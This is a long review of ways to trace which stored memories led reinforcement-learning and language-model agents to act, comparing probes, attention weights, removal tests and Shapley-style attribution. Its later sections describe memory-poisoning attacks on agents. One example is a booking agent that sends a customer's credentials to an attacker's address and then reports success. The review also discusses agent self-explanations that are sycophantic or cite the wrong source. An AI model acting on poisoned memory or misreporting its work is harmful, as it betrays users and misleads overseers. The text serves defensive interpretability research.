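Random directions, used as a control, worked surprisingly often. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route. Disturbing the memory along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent abandon that route for the long one, which is the obvious alternative. The strongest evidence for the box plan is therefore in layer 3, where the probe's directions worked 80.6% of the time and random ones almost never did.

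Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) could read much of a different Sokoban agent's plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 20 that track where boxes will go and 10 that track where the agent will go. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the agent plans to push a box right from there. Each channel holds one number per square, and each of those numbers is a single memory element. Another 29 channels combine several directions of movement.

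The labels were tested on 10,000 moves by editing channels to change the action the agent was about to take.

| What they edited | Agent took the new action |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next action over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for box movement | 82.5% |
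| Probe directions for agent movement | 20.7% |

The two highest figures are the least informative about planning, because those channels are the last stage before the action and editing them is close to editing the action directly. The 86.3% for box movement is more informative because the network has to translate a planned push into a move. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low figure for agent movement to moves on which the agent was pushing a box, when the agent-movement channels have no influence.

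In this network, single memory elements were better parts to select than the directions that probes found. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The success rates in the two tables aren't comparable, because the agents and the definitions of success differ.

Even here, a planned move can be represented by more than one element. Six channels represent pushing a box down, for at least two reasons. Information can spread only one square each time a layer runs, so copies in several layers allow a plan to grow faster. Some channels also hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while others hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box has to cross a square to the right and another has to cross it downwards later, a long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over. Someone who erased only the short-term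 channel could wrongly conclude that the agent had no plan for the second box.

### Looking and intervening

People labelled the channels by looking at them, just as the DRLViz experts looked at rows. This can go wrong because many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so a planned push can appear next to the box it belongs to. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated each shift by finding the alignment at which the objects on the board and the agent's later moves best predicted the channel. With the shifts corrected, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the box-movement channels, but also 0.40 with the channels that nobody could label. Some of the unlabelled channels may therefore contain parts of the plan that people failed to recognise.

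Intervention can also correct an explanation that fits everything an observer sees. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, which fits the explanation that it compares their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two unfinished plans into the starting memory, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each two squares short of connecting the box to its target. The agent took the longer route. When the longer plan was three squares short and the shorter plan was still two squares short, it took the shorter route.

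The agent's choice depended on how close each plan was to completion. Plans normally grow at a similar speed, so the shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the other. Saying that the agent chose a route because it was shorter would therefore predict most of its choices correctly but be wrong about how it makes them. Watching more ordinary games, or studying heat maps of them, would be unlikely to reveal the error, because the two explanations rarely predict different choices unless someone alters the memory.

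This is stronger evidence than the expert sessions with DRLViz produced, but it comes from one puzzle game and one type of network. Four more networks of that type, trained separately, developed similar channels. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

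## Does it help to build the agent so that it reads only a few memories?

Taufeeque and colleagues had to work out by hand what each of the Sokoban agent's 96 channels stood for. A designer can avoid some of this work by building the selection into the agent. The memory might receive only part of what the agent sees, or the agent might look up a few separate entries each time it acts. Either way, we know something about the selected subset before running any test.

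### Limiting what enters the memory

*Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a robot that collects items from shelves in a small warehouse. Items appear at random and expire after eight steps. The robot can see which items are waiting but not for how long. It therefore has to remember when each item appeared and whether it has been to that item's shelf since, but not the rest of its route.

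Write $H_t$ for the full history of observations and actions, $y_t$ for the hidden facts (here, the ages), and $d_t$ for a part of the history. Suau and colleagues call $d_t$ a d-separating set if the rest of the history adds nothing to what it reveals about the hidden facts:

$$\Pr(y_t \mid H_t) = \Pr(y_t \mid d_t)$$

What happens next depends only on the current observation, the hidden facts and the action. The robot can see the current observation, and $d_t$ contains everything the past can reveal about the hidden facts. The expected future reward of an action $a$ under the best policy is therefore the same whether the agent knows its whole history or only $d_t$ and the current observation $o_t$:

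$$Q^*(H_t, a) = Q^*(\langle d_t, o_t \rangle, a)$$

The current observation has to stay in the formula because the robot's position, though useless for working out an item's age, determines which items are close. The network therefore has two paths:

$$x_t = F(o_t), \qquad \hat d_t = G(\hat d_{t-1}, D(o_t))$$

The feedforward network $F$ receives the whole observation and keeps no memory, while the recurrent network $G$ receives only $D(o_t)$, the variables chosen for memory. The policy takes both outputs as input. In a standard recurrent network, by contrast, anything the agent needs for its current action also goes into the memory. If the designer can't tell which variables matter, the network can learn a filter in front of $G$. The filter's weights can be fixed or can change at every step, which helps when the relevant object moves around the screen.

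The journal version, *Influence-aware memory architectures for deep reinforcement learning in POMDPs* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2022), reports tests on four kinds of task. In the warehouse, the recurrent part received a hand-picked 24 of the 73 observed variables. At a road junction, it received a hand-picked 4 of 30, although cars that left the agent's view took 32 steps to return. In a third task, a maze, the agent had to remember an object from the first room. On all three, the design learned faster than a GRU and performed better at the end of training, even with only 16 recurrent elements in the warehouse and 32 in the other two tasks.

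The fourth kind of task was a set of Atari games in which each frame had a 50% chance of being replaced by a black screen. These are the average final scores:

| Game | Last 8 frames, no memory | Standard recurrent network | Influence-aware memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 26.57 | 21.32 | 83.10 |
| Pong | 18.07 | −20.25 | 20.07 |
| Space Invaders | 854.93 | 520.44 | 834.66 |
| Asteroids | 1,393.75 | 1,424.87 | 2,281.63 |
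| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,388.03 | 1,081.11 | 2,326.04 |

The standard recurrent network was a weak baseline. It scored close to −21 in Pong, the worst possible score, so it had learned almost nothing in that game. Compared with an agent that sees only the last eight frames, influence-aware memory scored far higher in Breakout and Asteroids and about the same in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man.

The second path helps explain decisions mainly by separating the present from the past. Erasing the Doom agent's memory also erased its view of the current screen, but erasing $\hat d_t$ leaves the current observation available through $x_t$. The restriction also rules out some explanations. If only the item variables enter the recurrent part, the robot can't be acting on a remembered view of anything else. But it can still remember facts that those variables reveal indirectly. An item that disappears before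 its order lapses must have been collected, so the item variables also show where the robot was at that moment.

The design doesn't show which memory caused a given decision. All 24 item histories share the same recurrent elements, so if the robot turns towards one shelf, we still need masks or swaps to tell whether it did so because that order was about to lapse. For the road junction, Suau and colleagues trained a decoder that could reconstruct cars outside the agent's view from the network's internal activity. Like any probe, the decoder shows what information the network holds, but not what the policy does with it.

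### Recounting key decisions

Keeping memories as separate entries makes it easier to list the ones an agent used. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, combine a deep network with a stored memory. Each entry holds one state of the environment and an estimate of the future reward from that state. During training, the entries shift towards states that the network evaluates badly. At each step, the agent finds the entry closest to its current state and averages the two estimates:

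$$V = \beta V_{\text{entry}} + (1 - \beta) V_{\text{network}}$$

The weight $\beta$ is close to 1 when the entry is very similar to the current state and falls towards 0 as the two become less similar.

To produce an explanation, the trained agent plays one test episode while a program records the closest entry, the action and $\beta$ at every step. If an entry occurs more than once, the program keeps only the step with the highest $\beta$. It then drops every step where $\beta$ is below 0.5, which leaves a list of states and actions in order. In a grid world, the list is a route to the goal with gaps in it. In another task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the list shows the main pushes in each direction.

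Blakeman and Mareschal describe the lists as short, and the lists do leave out many of the agent's actions. But their length depends on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.99 shortens the lists without changing how the agent decides.

They tested the lists by giving them to new agents. Whenever a new agent came close enough to a listed state, it took the listed action and adopted the listed value. On two grid worlds, agents given a list from the best of 12 fully trained agents solved the task within about 250 episodes, much sooner than agents without a list. In the car task, agents with a list learned faster and earned more reward on average, though the best of them did no better than the best agent without a list.

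Helping a learner doesn't show that a list is faithful. Blakeman and Mareschal used the same procedure to make lists from the same grid-world agent earlier in its training. There is no reason to think these lists were less faithful, but the learners given them often had worse final performance. A list can do well on this test because it comes from a good policy, and a route drawn by someone who had never seen the agent might have helped just as much.

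The control experiment supports the same conclusion. On the grid worlds, a random selection of the entries used in the test episode helped almost as much as the entries chosen by $\beta$, possibly because the stored values are useful even where the actions aren't. In the car task, the random selection did much worse, so choosing by $\beta$ does pick out more useful entries there.

A high $\beta$ also doesn't mean that the entry determined the action. Suppose an agent is choosing between left and right, and an entry's estimate gets 80% of the weight in the value of each move. If the entry's estimate is 0.5 for both, while the network's estimates are 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right, the totals are 0.44 and 0.48. The agent goes right entirely because of the network. The problem is worse if the agent learns a separate policy, because its actions then don't use the averaged value. The car agent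 probably works this way, since its actions are continuous. The entries would then have shaped its training but had no effect on the episode they are meant to explain.

Blakeman and Mareschal distinguish between *what* the key decisions were and *why* the agent made them, and their lists show what the decisions were. To investigate why the agent made them, they could delete the listed entries from the original agent and check which actions change.

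### Following a decision back through memory slots

*Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2020) traces what an agent reads from memory back to the moment it was written. It uses a differentiable neural computer, a recurrent network attached to a table of memory slots. At each step, the network can write its current state to the table, and it reads by taking a weighted average of all the slots. The original design can overwrite old slots, which would make it hard to trace a slot's content, so La Rosa and colleagues removed that ability.

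They tested the method in a T-shaped maze with a 25-step corridor. Every corridor cell shows a symbol for north or south, and only one of these symbols is the right direction at the junction. A number at the start indicates which cell that is. Suppose the number points to cell 2, which shows north. Tracing the decision then goes as follows:

1. The agent passes cell 2, sees the north symbol and writes its state to a slot, say slot 3. The program records the slot and the step.
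2. At the junction, the agent turns north. The program finds the slots with the highest read weights, and slot 3 is among them.
3. The record shows that the agent wrote slot 3 at cell 2, so the program reports the north symbol in cell 2 as the reason for the turn.

La Rosa and colleagues checked whether the two most-read slots included the one from the relevant cell. They allowed two because the agent might also need the number from the start. Even in the worst cases, the two slots included the right one at least 60% of the time. If the agent writes one slot per step, two random slots would include it about 8% of the time.

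The last step of the trace is the weakest, because a slot contains the state of a recurrent network, which can include information from any earlier step and not just the latest symbol. A slot written at cell 20 might still contain the symbol from cell 2, and the program would then report the wrong cell. La Rosa and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend tracing decisions to longer stretches of input. The recurrent network can also send information to the output without using the slots. An experimenter could test the trace by changing north to south in slot 3 and checking whether the agent turns the other way.

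In a more demanding test, the network read four-sentence stories and chose between two endings for each. The program counted how many of the most-read slots came from each sentence. In one story, Neil takes a ferry to Sicily, and the last sentence describes the island as breathtakingly beautiful. The network correctly chose the ending in which he enjoys Sicily. The sentence about the ferry received 87.2% of the reads and the last sentence only 12.7%, although most readers would point to the last sentence as the reason for choosing that ending.

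La Rosa and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked sentence was sufficient by giving the network only that sentence and checking whether it still chose the same ending.

| Sentence kept | Same ending chosen (test stories) |
|---|---|
| Most read | 63.8% |
| Random | 55.6% |
| Least read | 53.6% |

The ranking contains some information, but guessing would score about 50%, and the most-read sentence failed to reproduce the choice in more than a third of the stories. La Rosa and colleagues describe their explanations as prime implicants, which are minimal sets of facts that guarantee a result, but these figures are far from a guarantee. They also report that removing the top sentences changes the prediction, but the closest result in the table keeps only the least-read sentence, so it removes two other sentences as well.

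As a check, La Rosa and colleagues trained a network on stories in which some correct and incorrect endings had been switched. The least-read sentence now reproduced the network's choices 62.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the most-read sentence. They suggest that the network had learned to choose the ending *least* similar to what it read. A read weight shows how much of a slot went into the average, but not whether the slot's content favoured the decision or counted against it.

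### Does a high weight mean that an entry mattered?

Language researchers had already been arguing about this. Their networks use attention, which gives each word in a text a weight and averages the words' vectors by those weights, much as the neural computer does with its slots. Many researchers presented the highest-weighted words as the explanation of a prediction. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019).

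Jain and Wallace studied attention on eight text-classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. They compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the effect of leaving it out. Those two measures agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention. They then kept the trained network fixed and changed the attention weights, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals. They could often find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. If many sets of weights lead to the same answer, they argued, the original set can't be a faithful explanation of it.

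Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the conclusion from the altered weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each text. This doesn't show that any network would produce such weights by itself. Alternative weights were also easy to find. A film review in the data has about 179 words, and the network reduces them to a single score, so many combinations of weights will produce the same score. Attention could still be one explanation even if it isn't the only possible one.

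They also tested whether the networks needed attention by training them with equal weights on every word. Accuracy (measured by the F1 score) hardly changed on two news datasets, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, but fell more on medical records, from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes. Where equal weights work just as well, finding that altered weights leave the prediction unchanged is weak evidence about attention in general. Evaluators of an agent's memory need the same kind of baseline, such as a run in which the agent gives all its entries equal weight.

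Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different weights. This was possible, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. To compare the two kinds of weights, they gave them to a simpler network that looks at each word separately. These are its F1 scores:

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
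|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights aren't arbitrary, because they helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. But this test has the same weakness as giving an agent's list of decisions to a new learner. It shows that the weights mark words useful for the task, not that the original network based its prediction on those words.

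Both papers can be right about what they measured. The alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found are a case of overdetermination, like the two rocks and the bottle. Another route to the same answer exists, but the network may still have used the original one. The weak correlations they found are stronger evidence against attention as an explanation. We should expect these correlations to be weak because an entry's contribution is its weight multiplied by its content, as with the junction agent's memory elements, so a high weight alone doesn't make the contribution large.

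Later work supports looking at more than the attention weight. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith (2019) removed words to see how soon the decision flipped. Combining each weight with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than the weight alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists other proposed repairs, such as accounting for each vector's size, but also reports that some have asked why anyone should repair attention when direct measures of importance already exist.

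*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from language models told not to use a particular word. Among cases where the model was strongly inclined to use the word, average attention to it was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. Individual parts of the network may have differed, but someone looking only at these averages couldn't have told whether the model would obey.

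### Entries with a weight of exactly zero

The neural computer and most attention networks use soft weighting, in which every entry gets at least a small weight. The usual method is softmax, which makes each entry's weight proportional to the exponential of its match score. Hard selection gives most entries a weight of exactly zero. One way to do this is sparsemax, which subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the weights add up to 1.

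Suppose an agent has three entries. It adds up their contents, multiplied by their weights, and goes left if the total is positive.

| Entry | Match score | Content | Soft weight | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1 (right) | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | +1 (left) | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | +1 (left) | 0.18 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.10, left | −0.20, right |

With soft weights, the agent goes left even though the entry with the highest weight favours right. If we remove C, which has the lowest weight, the total falls to −0.10 and the agent goes right. An explanation that listed only the top one or two entries would therefore omit an entry that the decision depends on. With sparsemax, removing C changes nothing, so A and B are sufficient for this decision by construction.

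Hiding low-weighted entries afterwards doesn't have this effect, because those entries still went into the agent's calculation. Blakeman and Mareschal's threshold and La Rosa and colleagues' list of most-read slots both shorten the explanation in this way.

Even hard selection guarantees only that unread entries didn't affect *this step* through the memory. An entry that the agent read ten steps ago may still influence the current decision through a recurrent state, or may have led the agent to its current situation. Unread entries can also act as backups. If we delete A and let the agent choose again, C gets a weight of 0.15 and contributes to the decision.

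*Memory Wrap* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) uses sparsemax in image classifiers. For each batch of images, the network receives 100 random training images as its memory. It compares the new image with each of them, and sparsemax gives positive weights only to the few that match best. The network then passes the weighted average of those few, along with the new image's own features, to its last layer. The images with positive weights are the explanation.

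To check the explanations, La Rosa and colleagues took the memory image with the highest weight and classified it as if it were a new image. With 5,000 training images, the memory image received the same label as the original image 94.56% of the time for photographs of house numbers and 88.49% for images of everyday objects. They conclude that the ranking is reliable. But the weights measure similarity, and a network usually gives similar images the same label, so the result would be much the same if the last layer ignored the memory.

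The last layer could decide without using the memory, because it also receives the new image's features directly. La Rosa and colleagues therefore built a version whose last layer receives only the memory average. With 5,000 training images and one of their networks, this version was about as accurate as the full one on house numbers (88.77% against 88.68%). With 1,000, it was less accurate (60.60% against 66.93%). A designer can therefore force every decision to go through the memory, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. The last layer of this version receives information only from the memory images with positive weights, though the new image still determines which images those are.

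The weights can be useful even if they don't faithfully explain the prediction. The full version trained on 5,000 house numbers was right 88.68% of the time overall, but only 49.02% of the time when the highest-weighted memory image had a different label from the one the network predicted. A user could treat such a mismatch as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

Hard selection also makes the remaining tests much easier. If an agent reads five entries, there are only 32 combinations to test. An experimenter can replay the decision with every combination instead of relying on a greedy search, then identify the smallest sufficient one and see which entries are necessary and which are interchangeable. When removing entries, the experimenter should keep the weights of the others fixed or report that they were recomputed.

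## How can one find which stored memories led a language model agent to act?

In most language model agents, retrieval selects some memory entries and copies only those into the model's prompt. A log of these entries rules out almost all the others as direct influences on the agent's action at that step. The log doesn't show whether the model acted on one of the retrieved entries, several together, or none.

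### What a retrieval log leaves open

Retrieval systems usually pick entries that are similar to the task, but a similar entry may not affect the agent's action. In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how often retrieved entries have no effect. They studied an agent that answers questions about long conversations and retrieves five entries per question from a store of 11,302. They added false entries to the retrieved ones and kept only the cases in which these made the agent answer wrongly in a particular pattern. Of 7,986 proposed additions, 1,178 (14.8%) met this condition. Some of the others may have had an effect that didn't fit the pattern, but many probably left the answer unchanged.

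An entry's appearance is also a poor guide to whether it caused an action. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five entries before it searches for a flight and pays. One entry looks suspicious because its text is unusual and it scores high on relevance and attention, but it is harmless. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent sends the customer's credentials to that address and reports a successful booking. Only changing the routine entry prevents the leak.

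A developer who has only a log can still trace some details. For example, if the payment address in the agent's tool call appears in one memory entry and nowhere else in the prompt, it almost certainly came from that entry. This explains where the address came from, but not why the agent decided to pay. The developer should also search the logs of earlier steps, because a plan still in the prompt may be based on entries the agent read during those steps.

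Logs from many runs can show which kinds of mistake are associated with failure. In *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a language model checked complete logs for several kinds of mistake without knowing whether the runs had succeeded. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This can help developers decide what to fix first, but it doesn't identify the memory entry behind any particular action.

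### Asking the agent

The simplest method is to ask the agent which entry it relied on. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give several reasons to distrust such answers. A model writes its explanation by the same process as any other text, with no access to a record of how it reached its decision. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Models also tend to agree with the people they talk to, so an agent may simply confirm a developer's suspicion about an entry. The paper discusses explanations in general and doesn't test statements about memory, but the same problems apply to them.

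Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts becomes part of the input for the action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests the effect of this reasoning on agents that move files and should leave locked ones alone. The researchers made pairs of histories that differ only in whether one log file starts out locked, then combined the history from one version with the reasoning written for the other. With the matching reasoning, neither of two models ever moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. In a variant where the lock changed partway through, swapping the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed Qwen3-8B's choice in at most two pairs.

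So the written reasoning can cause the action but may still cite the wrong memory. An agent might write "according to entry 3" after taking the fact from entry 5. When an experimenter removes an entry and replays the decision, the agent also has to write its reasoning again. If the experimenter keeps the recorded reasoning, the action will hardly ever change, because the entry has already influenced that reasoning.

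### Removing one entry at a time

To check a claim about entry 3, a developer can take it out of the prompt and rerun the step. Let $M$ be the set of retrieved entries and $v(S)$ the probability of the recorded action when the model sees only the entries in $S$. The effect of removing entry $i$ is

$$d_i = v(M) - v(M \setminus \{i\})$$

which is the comprehensiveness score for a subset of one. Five entries take six measurements, one with everything in place and one for each removal. The retrieved set has to stay frozen, or the next-best entry will fill the gap. For long prompts, *AttriBoT* (2024) offers cheaper approximations, such as making the measurements on a smaller model, though smaller models give scores less faithful to those of the original.

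When removing a memory entry changes the agent's action, the entry's content isn't always the cause. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different outputs on identical inputs, and that a missing comma can change a prediction. The developer therefore needs several runs per measurement and a control, such as removing an unrelated entry of similar length. It also makes sense to remove all the entries first, because if the action stays the same, it may not have depended on any of them.

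Single removal works well if one entry is responsible. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on 745 test cases built from 368 questions, with Kimi-k2.6 as the agent and another model judging the answers. Each method had to find the false entries so that the agent could answer without them. In 375 cases with a single false entry, single removal restored the correct answer 87.2% of the time. In 285 cases with two false entries, either of which was enough to cause the error, it did so only 6.3% of the time.

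In one of these cases, the question was which month John was in Italy. The right answer was December 2023, but two paraphrased false entries gave January. The agent's average score was 1 without them and 0.5 with either one or both. Removing just one left the score at 0.5, so single removal flagged neither.

### Two entries with the same content

Suppose an agent is booking a seat on a flight and has retrieved three entries:

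- A: "Asked for a window seat in March."
- B: "Likes to sit by the window."
- C: "Usually flies in the morning."

The agent books a window seat with probability 0.9 if it has A or B, and with probability 0.2 if it has neither.

| Entries kept | Probability of window | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 | window |
| B, C | 0.9 | window |
| A, C | 0.9 | window |
| A, B | 0.9 | window |
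| C | 0.2 | aisle |

Removing entries A and B together changes the action, but removing one entry at a time gives all three entries a score of zero, so A and B look as irrelevant as C.

The Shapley value, the idea from cooperative game theory on which SHAP is based, avoids this. Imagine adding the entries to an empty memory one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. With $K$ entries, this average is

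$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K - |S| - 1)!}{K!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Three entries can be added in six orders. In three of them, A comes before B and raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. In the other three, B has already raised it and A adds nothing. A's Shapley value, its average gain over the six orders, is therefore 0.35. B's is also 0.35, and C's is 0. The values always add up to the difference between the probability with the full memory and the probability with none, which is 0.7 here.

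An equal split can hide an important difference, though. Suppose A were "Wants the same seat as last time" and B were "Sat by the window last time". Now the agent needs both entries, and the probability is 0.9 with both and 0.2 otherwise. The Shapley values are the same as before:

| Score of entry A | Either entry is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the full memory | 0 | 0.7 |
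| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Added to an empty memory | 0.7 | 0 |

A developer who knows only that A and B have 0.35 each can't tell whether removing one of them would change the booking. An interaction score for the pair can settle this:

$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

It comes to −0.7 when the entries duplicate each other and +0.7 when the agent needs both.

### Fitting a linear model to random removals

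Twenty entries already have more than a million subsets. *ContextCite* (2024) deals with this by sampling. It works as follows:

1. Keep or drop each entry at random, and note the choices as a mask of ones and zeros.
2. Compute the probability that the model gives to its *original* response when it sees only the entries kept. The model doesn't have to write a new response, so this takes a single pass.
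3. Repeat with more random masks.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the mask, and use each entry's weight as its score.

With $p$ for the probability and $z_i$ for entry $i$'s place in the mask, the linear model is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same approach and explains why it uses log-odds and Lasso. A linear model can output any number, so it suits the log-odds on the left better than a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. Lasso, the fitting method, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits language models because a passage often depends on only a few sources, and it means there can be fewer masks than sources.

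*ContextCite* measured how far the linear model's predictions were from the probabilities Llama-3-8B actually gave when responding to 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, one of news articles and one of questions. The sources were parts of supplied texts rather than entries in an agent's memory, but the calculation is the same.

In the seat example with duplicate entries, fitting the linear model without the penalty, and with every combination weighted equally, gives A and B a weight of 1.79 each and C a weight of 0. The method can detect duplicates because some masks contain only one of them. But a weighted sum can't represent the fact that either entry is enough. With A removed, the linear model predicts a probability of 0.79, but the true probability is still 0.90. With both removed, it predicts 0.38 instead of 0.20. The weights are useful for finding candidate entries, which the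 developer can then test by running the agent without them.

### Removing entries and checking the result

Yang and colleagues' method, MeClear, estimates Shapley values and then makes such a check. It uses the correctness of the answer as $v$, so a harmful entry has a negative value. It first measures the effect of removing each entry alone, then averages each entry's effect over 16 random orders of the entries. Next, it reruns the agent without the most harmful entry, without the two most harmful, and so on. It chooses the smallest removal with the best result, provided that the agent answers correctly in two separate trials. If no removal passes, it leaves the memory unchanged.

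The comparison is always with the full set of retrieved entries. These are the results over all 745 cases:

| Method | Correct answer restored | Exactly the false entries found |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 56.8% | 34.2% |
| ContextCite | 81.5% | 43.5% |
| ProxySPEX, which also scores pairs | 77.3% | 54.2% |
| MeClear | 82.3% | 47.0% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from removing entries in combination, and little from using the Shapley value. ContextCite does almost as well as MeClear, and Yang and colleagues find no clear difference between the two on any of their measures. They also report 80.5% for MeClear in another breakdown, which would put it slightly behind ContextCite. A language model that read the entries and picked out the harmful ones did far worse than either, restoring the correct answer in about 44% of cases.

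The two columns also show that a repair can succeed even when the explanation is wrong. MeClear restored more than four fifths of the answers but found exactly the right entries in fewer than half of the cases. It often removed harmless entries along with the false ones. That may be fine for a user who wants the right answer, but someone investigating the error would be told that harmless entries helped cause it.

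Sampling orders also adds error. Yang and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on this error. By that bound, they would need more than 4,000 orders to guarantee, at 95% confidence, errors below 0.05, their threshold for calling an entry harmful, but they used 16. The bound is very cautious, and going from 4 orders to 16 raised the share of false entries that MeClear ranked at the top from 67.6% to 85.9%. Still, in the case about Italy, the two paraphrases got values of −0.094 and −0.219, although they had the same effect. Five retrieved entries and two false ones have only 128 combinations, so here one could calculate the Shapley values exactly for the measured scores.

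To explain a decision, we would also need $v$ to measure something other than correctness, such as the probability of the recorded action, as in the seat example. If an entry changes the agent's answer from one wrong answer to another, correctness stays the same and the entry scores zero, even though it determined what the agent did.

### Replaying the rest of the task

Pan and colleagues measure both the next action and its later consequences. For each retrieved entry, at each point where the agent acts, they make a pair of replays:

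1. They restore the situation just before the action, with the same model checkpoint, tool state, environment and random seed.
2. They let the agent continue to the end of the task with all four of its retrieved entries unchanged.
3. They let it continue again from the same point with one entry neutralised. A language model rewrites that entry to take out any suspected harmful instruction and leave the harmless facts in place.
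4. They compare the two runs on four points: whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack disappeared, whether a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.
5. They do this three times and, for each point, record the majority result.

The next action counts as changed if the agent picks a different tool, different arguments or a different sequence of calls, but not if only the wording differs. Measuring this single-step action agreement separately from the three outcomes makes it possible to detect a changed decision even when the task ends the same way.

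Neutralising an entry avoids a problem with deletion. If the entry with the attacker's payment address also contained the customer's passport number, deleting the whole entry might make the agent stop to ask for the number, a change unrelated to the attack. But neutralising barely changes an entry with nothing harmful in it, so that entry scores zero even if the agent relied on it completely. The method can therefore find which entries led an agent to a harmful action, but it can't explain an ordinary correct decision.

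The majority vote filters out most accidental changes. If an action changes by accident in 10% of replays, and the replays are independent, at least two of three will change only 2.8% of the time. The vote also hides weaker effects, since an entry that really changes the action 40% of the time passes the vote only 35% of the time. Comparing repeated replays of the original entries would show how often actions change by accident.

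Pan and colleagues consider replays too slow for an agent in use, so they trained a smaller language model to predict their results from what is known before the agent acts. They tested it on three collections of attacks on agents' memories. The scores below, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, measure how well each method ranks the entries that made a difference above those that didn't. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of entries that made a difference.

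| Attacks | Random ranking | Best general language model | DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| AgentPoison | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| MPBench | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Results were similar with two other agents, Gemma-4-12B-IT and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best general model, Claude Opus 5 with a few worked examples, was still far from predicting what a replay would show, even though it could read the entries, the task and the history. Leaving out the history lowered DriftGuard's score on AgentPoison from 0.61 to 0.47, presumably because the same entry can be harmless at one step and decisive at another.

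The correct answers in this test came from the replays, so the scores measure how well the trained model predicts a replay's result, not whether replays identify the right entry. The system's success as a defence doesn't show that they do either. In one set of tasks, neutralising the entries it flagged cut the success rate of a delayed attack from 77.4% to 3.3%. But it flagged every entry with an estimated risk of at least 0.033, and a threshold that low can catch many harmless entries along with the harmful one.

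Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one entry at a time misses interactions between entries. This matters for their own tests because one of the attacks poisons three entries per task. If any one of the three is enough to mislead the agent, neutralising them one at a time would give all three a score of zero, as in the window seat example.

### Comparing one memory with none

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to decide whether an agent should store an entry. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant that suits a vegetarian colleague, and the agent mistakenly records that the user is vegetarian. Three weeks later, when the user asks for a steakhouse for a birthday, the agent warns them about meat.

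To catch such entries early, ConMem generates three future requests: one where the entry should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where using it would be a mistake. A model answers each request twice, once with the entry and once without. A judge picks the better answer without being told which one was written with the entry, and an auditor (also a language model) decides whether the entry caused the difference. Each request then adds or subtracts points, and ConMem stores the entry if the total is positive.

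This corresponds to the last row of the table for the two seat entries, where A is added to an empty memory. Each duplicate gets full credit, and an entry that works only together with another gets none. ConMem uses invented requests and makes no comparison with the full memory, so it can't show which entry led to a decision the agent has already made.

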